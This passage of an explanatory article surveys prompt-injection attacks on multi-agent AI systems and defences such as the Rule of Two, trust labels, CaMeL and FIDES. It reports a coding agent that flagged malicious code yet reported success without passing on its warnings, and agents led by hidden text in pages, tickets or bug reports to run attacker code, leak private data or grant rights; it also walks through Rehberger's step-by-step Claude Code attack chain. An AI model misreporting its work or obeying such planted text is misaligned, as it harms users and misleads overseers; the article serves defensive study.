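Tenable demonstrated its attack on one product and did not publish success rates. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured a related attack on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They assumed that every agent was honest and that the attacker controlled only a page or file that the user asked about.

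The attack imitates an error message. A sub-agent tries to open a file and finds text claiming that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The sub-agent reports this to the orchestrator as a technical problem. The orchestrator's job includes finding ways around problems, so it tells another agent to run the file. This gives the attacker remote control of the computer, even though each agent has done roughly what its developer wanted.

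Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data, such as the contents of a page, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators use the metadata to decide which agent to call next. A developer who carefully marks page contents as untrusted could still leave the metadata open to another confused deputy attack, because the attacker's words arrive as a status report from a trusted agent.

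The researchers ran each combination of framework, model, request and error message ten times. When the attack started from a web page, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. These averages may be too low, because a simple mean of the four models' results for AutoGen's three orchestrators gives 67% to 77%, while the paper reports 58% to 64%. Older prompt injection templates almost never worked on the same systems.

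Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not prevent the attack. When someone asked GPT-4o directly to run the harmful code, it refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the request came through a web page and an orchestrator, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of tests.

Stealing data was harder, perhaps because it took more steps. In Crew AI, a hostile page got the agents to compile the user's personal information and send it to the attacker in 3% to 27% of runs. The rate was highest when the stronger model, GPT-4o, filled both roles. All the models in the study are now old, and Triedman and colleagues did not test defences, so we can't infer from these figures how a current commercial assistant would do.

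In several runs, a coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it. It then reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

Having the orchestrator check results more carefully only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, but those errors were accidental. If an orchestrator reads a hostile result to check it, the attacker's text is already in its context window.

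### When an agent recruits a more powerful one

In AG Studio, only the Lead can delegate. Other products let agents find and call each other, so an agent that follows an injected instruction can call another agent to use tools it doesn't have itself.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this in ServiceNow's Now Assist, which companies use for jobs such as handling support tickets. He set up one agent that read and categorised tickets and another that could read, create and update records. He then used an account with few rights to file a ticket containing a hidden instruction. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent called the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had filed. He could then read the contents of a ticket his account had no permission to open.

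This worked because the agents acted with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Three default settings also helped: the standard models supported agent discovery, the software grouped agents in the same channel into one team, and it made each published agent visible to the others. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to give a user administrator rights.

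The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. ServiceNow agreed that the system worked as intended and clarified the risks in its documentation. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors such agents. It also reports no success rate, but one success is enough to show that a narrow set of tools doesn't confine an agent that can pass tasks to another agent.

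### Making results safer to use

#### Structured results

A result can't contain an instruction if its format only allows other kinds of data. The research agent could replace its summary with four fixed fields: the size of the grant, the deadline, the maximum number of staff, and whether applicants must declare loans. Ordinary code would reject anything that wasn't a number, a date, or a yes or no.

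To see how much this restricts an attacker, suppose the fields allow 100 amounts, 365 dates, 250 staff limits and 2 answers about loans. There are then 100 × 365 × 250 × 2 = 18,250,000 possible results, or about 24 bits of information. A 1,000-character summary using a set of 64 characters could carry 6,000 bits. More importantly, none of the possible results contains an instruction that the orchestrator could follow.

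The fields can still be false. A hostile page could list a past deadline, and the owner might miss the grant. But the damage is limited to bad advice about this grant, as long as the orchestrator doesn't use the fields to decide whom to email or what to reveal.

Error reports need the same treatment, since Triedman and colleagues' attack came through one. The research agent could choose from a short list, such as "done", "page not found" and "access denied", without adding an explanation. Code could then allow only a retry or a message to the owner, so that a failed page read never led to running a program. The list should also include "suspicious content", so that a sub-agent can warn the orchestrator. An attacker might stop a sub-agent from using that option, but the other limits would still apply.

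Fixed fields work badly when the user wants prose, because a blog post can't be reduced to four numbers. A field for "other conditions" would catch the rule about ovens but bring back the original problem. As a compromise, the software could show the text to the owner without adding it to the main model's context window. She could read the summary safely enough, but the assistant would have to send her follow-up questions about it back to the research agent.

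#### Narrow permissions

Each sub-agent should have only the tools its task requires, and the developer should count the ability to call other agents as a tool. The ticket-reading agent needed to read one ticket and had no need to find an agent that could change records. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each with only what one kind of task needs, so that a harmless agent can't reach a powerful one. AppOmni accepts that this reduces the possible damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

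The orchestrator needs limits too, because it can often call every agent. AG Studio's Lead has few tools, but an attacker who influenced it could make the Page agent remove widgets. If code sets a request's permissions before routing, those permissions should also limit every sub-agent the orchestrator calls.

#### Separate approval

Some tasks need a powerful agent, such as the owner's request for an email to her accountant. Software can then ask her to approve before the email agent acts. Costello says his attacks succeeded only where agents' tools ran without supervision, and he recommends a supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. An administrator who had asked only for a ticket's category would have good reason to refuse a request to copy a different ticket.

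OpenAI warns that splitting a workflow among agents too early creates more points where someone has to give approval. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that send or change something, and to let the research agent open permitted pages without it.

Ordinary code should write the approval request from the exact action the agent is about to take. An agent that has read hostile text might describe an email as "Summary for your accountant" when the recipient is books@attacker.example. The owner needs to see the address and the full message, including any mention of her loan.

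## Limits on combining private data, untrusted text and actions

Reading the grant page, looking up the bakery owner's loan and sending an email she has asked for are each harmless if the assistant can't do anything else. But if it can do all three in one conversation, a hidden sentence on the page could get it to email her loan balance to a stranger. A permission check applied to each tool separately would approve every step.

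Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it has:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

Data theft requires an assistant to have access to private data, read untrusted text and be able to take actions, so removing any one of these prevents it. Willison considers the ability to take actions the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

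A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to untrusted text and let it act publicly. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked a Claude agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. GitHub's official connector let the agent read public bug reports, read the user's private projects and propose changes to public ones. The researchers filed a bug report asking for a list of everything the user was working on. When the user asked the agent to look at the reports, it named the private projects in a proposed change to a public project.

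Users can also combine private data, untrusted text and actions themselves by connecting tools from different companies. Each company can secure its own tool, but none controls how the tools are combined.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of the following properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
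- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

The main difference from the trifecta is that C includes harmful changes as well as leaks. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this because the trifecta covers only data theft.

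Both rules flag the bakery owner's assistant because it can read a stranger's page, use her loan balance and send email. They would flag it even without the email agent, since the web reader can send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests. For a travel assistant that reads untrusted text and has access to private data, Meta recommends asking the user to confirm each action and not opening addresses the agent has constructed. With the same limits, the bakery's assistant could read the page and use the loan balance.

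Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. The bakery's assistant could fetch the grant page and its eligibility rules first, then permanently turn off the web reader and email agent before loading the loan balance. The assistant would then be unable to send the balance out, even if the page contained a hidden instruction to do so. To email her accountant, the owner would have to start a new session, and any text she carried over from the old session could include the attacker's instruction.

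#### Harm without a leak

Suppose the assistant can't send anything out but can still edit the owner's files. If it follows a hidden instruction on the page to delete her draft application, she loses the draft even though the trifecta is incomplete without outside communication. The Rule of Two covers this case because the draft is private and deleting it changes state.

Suppose a different assistant has no private data and only updates the bakery's public website. A hidden sentence could get it to announce that the bakery has closed. This assistant has only A and C, so the Rule of Two permits it, unless the developer counts the website as a sensitive system. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes how Meta's diagram labels any two properties "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected that A and C together can do harm even without private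 data. Meta is more cautious in its text, where it claims only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences", so developers should treat the rule as a minimum.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI demonstrates an attack it found that does not steal data. An attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Both rules would have flagged an agent with these abilities, but a filter that looked only for secrets in outgoing messages could have approved the resignation.

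### Trust labels

Both rules are blunt, because they apply to everything an agent does in a session. Trust labels, which record where data came from and who may see it, allow finer decisions. Software stores each label separately from the text, so an attacker can't change it by writing "this page is trusted".

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists its permitted readers. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

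readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second.

Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two tests. The trust test requires that nothing untrusted influenced the action, and the reader test requires that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

Suppose the owner lets her accountant see her finances, and the software has recorded that the loan memory came from her own words. The policy in this example allows actions that pass both tests, asks her about those that fail only the trust test, and blocks those that fail the reader test:

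| Data or action, in order | Trust | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's message | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| Fetch the address she typed | Trusted | Anyone | Allow |
| The grant page | Untrusted | Anyone | None needed |
| The loan memory | Trusted | Owner, accountant | None needed |
| A summary based on all of these | Untrusted | Owner, accountant | Show it to the owner |
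| Email the summary to her accountant | Untrusted | Owner, accountant | Ask the owner |
| Email the summary to books@attacker.example | Untrusted | Owner, accountant | Block |
| Fetch example.org/rules | Untrusted | Owner, accountant | Block |

The last decision is strict because the model chose the address after reading the loan memory. The address doesn't contain the loan balance, but the choice of address could still reveal something from that memory to the operator of example.org, who isn't a permitted reader. The software can't determine whether it does.

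The first fetch passed only because the software made it before loading the memory. An assistant that always loads memories first, like the reSpeaker design, would give that fetch the memory's label and block the page the owner asked for. A more precise system could label the address separately, because she typed it herself.

Developers can choose a looser policy, such as the one for sending chat messages in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks the user. Under this policy, the assistant could conveniently email the accountant without asking, but the grant page could then put false claims in a message sent in the owner's name.

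Labels also prevent leaks that don't involve an attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails can be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

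### Separating the planner from the reader

Once the grant page is in the context window, everything the model produces afterwards is labelled untrusted, so the policy may block most of its actions.

Willison's Dual LLM pattern avoids this by using two models. The planner reads the user's request and chooses the tools, but it never reads untrusted text, so an attacker can't get instructions to it. The reader processes the untrusted text and has no tools. A hostile page may completely control the reader, but can only make it return a bad answer.

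This is stricter than using a separate browsing agent, where a model with access to private data may read the agent's result. Here, the software stores the reader's answer under a name such as "grant_rules". The planner can tell a tool to use "grant_rules" without reading its contents.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. Willison credits it to Google DeepMind and considered it the first promising step after two and a half years of little progress. For the bakery owner's request to read the page and send her accountant a summary, it would work like this:

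1. The planner reads her message and writes a short program that fetches the page, has the reader summarise it and emails the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. The software tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the tags, which are necessary because a fixed plan can still use false data. If the program took the accountant's address from the page, the attacker could put their own address there, and the plan would run as written and send them the summary. A policy can prevent this by rejecting any recipient whose address came from a web page.

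The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on this benchmark than several simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task after it, with a comparatively modest loss in completed tasks.

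*The Framing Gap* reports that agents leaked a secret in 21.2% of tests when untrusted text was not separated, 38.8% when it had its own channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a published defence that trains the model. It treats these three rates as roughly equivalent. With CaMeL, the rate was 0%.

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can predict. The planner's program can branch on whether the bakery is eligible, for example, but the page can't add a step. If the owner asked the assistant to do whatever the page required, the planner would have very little information for choosing the steps.

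### What FIDES blocks and what it costs

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner plan one step at a time. It hides data from the planner only when adding that data would make the planner's context less trusted. If the planner needs information from the hidden data, it can send the reader a question with a limited set of answers.

For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner has the reader check for a request and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a hidden value, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can influence the yes or no but can't use it to send the planner an instruction, because it is only one bit.

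Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, an ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies turned off, about the same as the 20 allowed by a simpler defence that has the model discard unnecessary tools at the start. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded.

An ordinary agent with the same policies also stopped every attack. What FIDES adds is that the agent can complete more tasks under those policies. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

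| Task type | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Full protection therefore lowered task success by about 34 percentage points. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. The drop would probably be smaller with current models.

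A better model can't recover all of the loss, though, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

The security result also depended on accurate labels. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so the researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer would have to predict which fields attackers will use.

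### Successors and deployment

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a team of agents is secure if each one uses CaMeL. In their test, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database and another sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The orchestrator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text loses its label when it passes from one agent to another.

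Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knew about the gap left by protecting each agent separately could still design an attack to exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

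Other work aims for mathematical guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of agents, changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted. The proof can't establish that a developer labelled the data correctly. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

Developers can already try some of this. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental. GitHub's Copilot command-line program also has an experimental version, which users must turn on. It doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or connectors from other companies.

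GitHub's connector can now label data from public projects as public and untrusted, and data from private projects as private and trusted. These labels would stop Milanta and Beurer-Kellner's attack, because the policy wouldn't let an agent post publicly after reading both kinds of data. But trusting data from private projects is risky if a colleague has pasted in text from a stranger.

More seriously, the Agent Framework treats unlabelled data sources as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label can let an attack through. Microsoft is considering making "untrusted" the default.

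### What labels cannot stop

Labels don't show whether an answer is true. A hostile page could make the reader return a false answer in the right format, just as it could with a sub-agent's fixed fields. For example, the answer could be that the grant excludes businesses with loans. The software would correctly label this answer untrusted, but the assistant might still show it to the owner.

Costa and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an email causes the reader to return an empty summary. A developer could forbid the agent from using any untrusted content in its messages, but then the agent could never send a summary of a web page.

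Some leaks also remain possible. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers data that flows directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes, or when. They considered a stronger guarantee that would cover these inferences, but say it would essentially ban any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private.

A label is also reliable only if the software has correctly recorded where the text came from. If an attacker plants a memory and the software records it as the owner's words, the policy will treat it as trusted.

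### Training, classifiers and confirmation prompts

Commercial assistants also use less restrictive defences. Companies train models to ignore injected instructions, use classifiers to detect attacks, and ask users to confirm risky actions.

For Atlas, OpenAI trained a model to invent prompt injection attacks. This model proposes an injected instruction, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the instruction. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that worked. This training makes attacks harder without removing any of the user's tools. But OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

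A classifier can inspect text before the agent reads it. OpenAI argues that classifiers usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie and the classifier often lacks the necessary context. One attack from 2025 looked like an ordinary email about a company restructuring and worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same problem. Willison describes how Aim Labs got an attack email past Copilot's classifiers by addressing the instructions to the recipient and never mentioning AI. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

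A defence that performs well in tests may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Willison reports that in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

Asking the user for confirmation works only if the user reads the request. In a test with 1,053 paid developers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether actions can go ahead without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People may be less careful in a paid study than on their own computers, but the result still casts doubt on the Rule of Two, which often relies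 on a person's approval when a task needs all three properties.

Labels can make confirmation requests more useful by making them rarer. In the bakery example, the owner has to confirm only one email under the policy, and the request can show that a web page influenced the email's contents.

### Two results for Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. It published a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company it had commissioned, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. Soon afterwards, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that an attack by Johann Rehberger on the same product had worked up to 80% of the time. The two tests differed in several ways:

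| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Task | 72 scenarios | Summarise a web page |
| Attack | Injected instructions that Anthropic had not seen | A chain of steps designed around Claude's likely reactions |
| Attempts | 720 | 15, in three variants |
| What counted as success | Not defined in the passages Willison quotes | The attacker's code ran on the user's computer |
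| Success rate | 0% | 60% to 80%, depending on the variant |

Rehberger's attack began with a website that appeared to hold an archive of notebook records:

1. The site rejected Claude's usual fetch tool, so Claude downloaded the material with a command instead.
2. The download contained encoded records and a program for decoding them.
3. Claude refused to run the unknown program and wrote its own decoder.
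4. Claude's decoder relied on a standard Python component, but Python loaded a file with the same name that the attacker had included in the download.
5. The attacker's file ran, and opened the computer's calculator as a harmless demonstration.

Claude's refusal in the third step was sensible, and Rehberger had planned for it. Each step looked harmless by itself. A test that mainly checks whether a model obeys malicious instructions could miss this kind of attack.

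The test results and Rehberger's are compatible. If the 720 attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. But attempts at the same scenario probably weren't independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested, whereas Rehberger looked for one attack that worked, as a real attacker would.

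Rehberger's percentages are imprecise because each variant had only five runs, so a single run accounts for the difference between 60% and 80%. He calls the results representative of a motivated attack, but not comprehensive. Even one success in five would be serious for someone who stores passwords on their computer.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier", rather than a security guarantee. He recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, and controlling their network access. A label policy could also have stopped the attack by blocking code from running alongside untrusted files, but this would interfere with a lot of normal programming, which depends on code that strangers wrote.

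### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages. It removes part of the trifecta by restricting network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI began rolling it out in June 2026 to free and paid personal accounts, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

Willison approves of the design because it enforces the limits with fixed rules rather than with a model that an attacker could mislead. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

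Lockdown Mode leaves the other two parts of the trifecta in place. ChatGPT can still use private data and read injected instructions, including any in an uploaded file. OpenAI designed the mode to prevent leaks, so the bakery owner shouldn't rely on it to protect her files from harmful changes.
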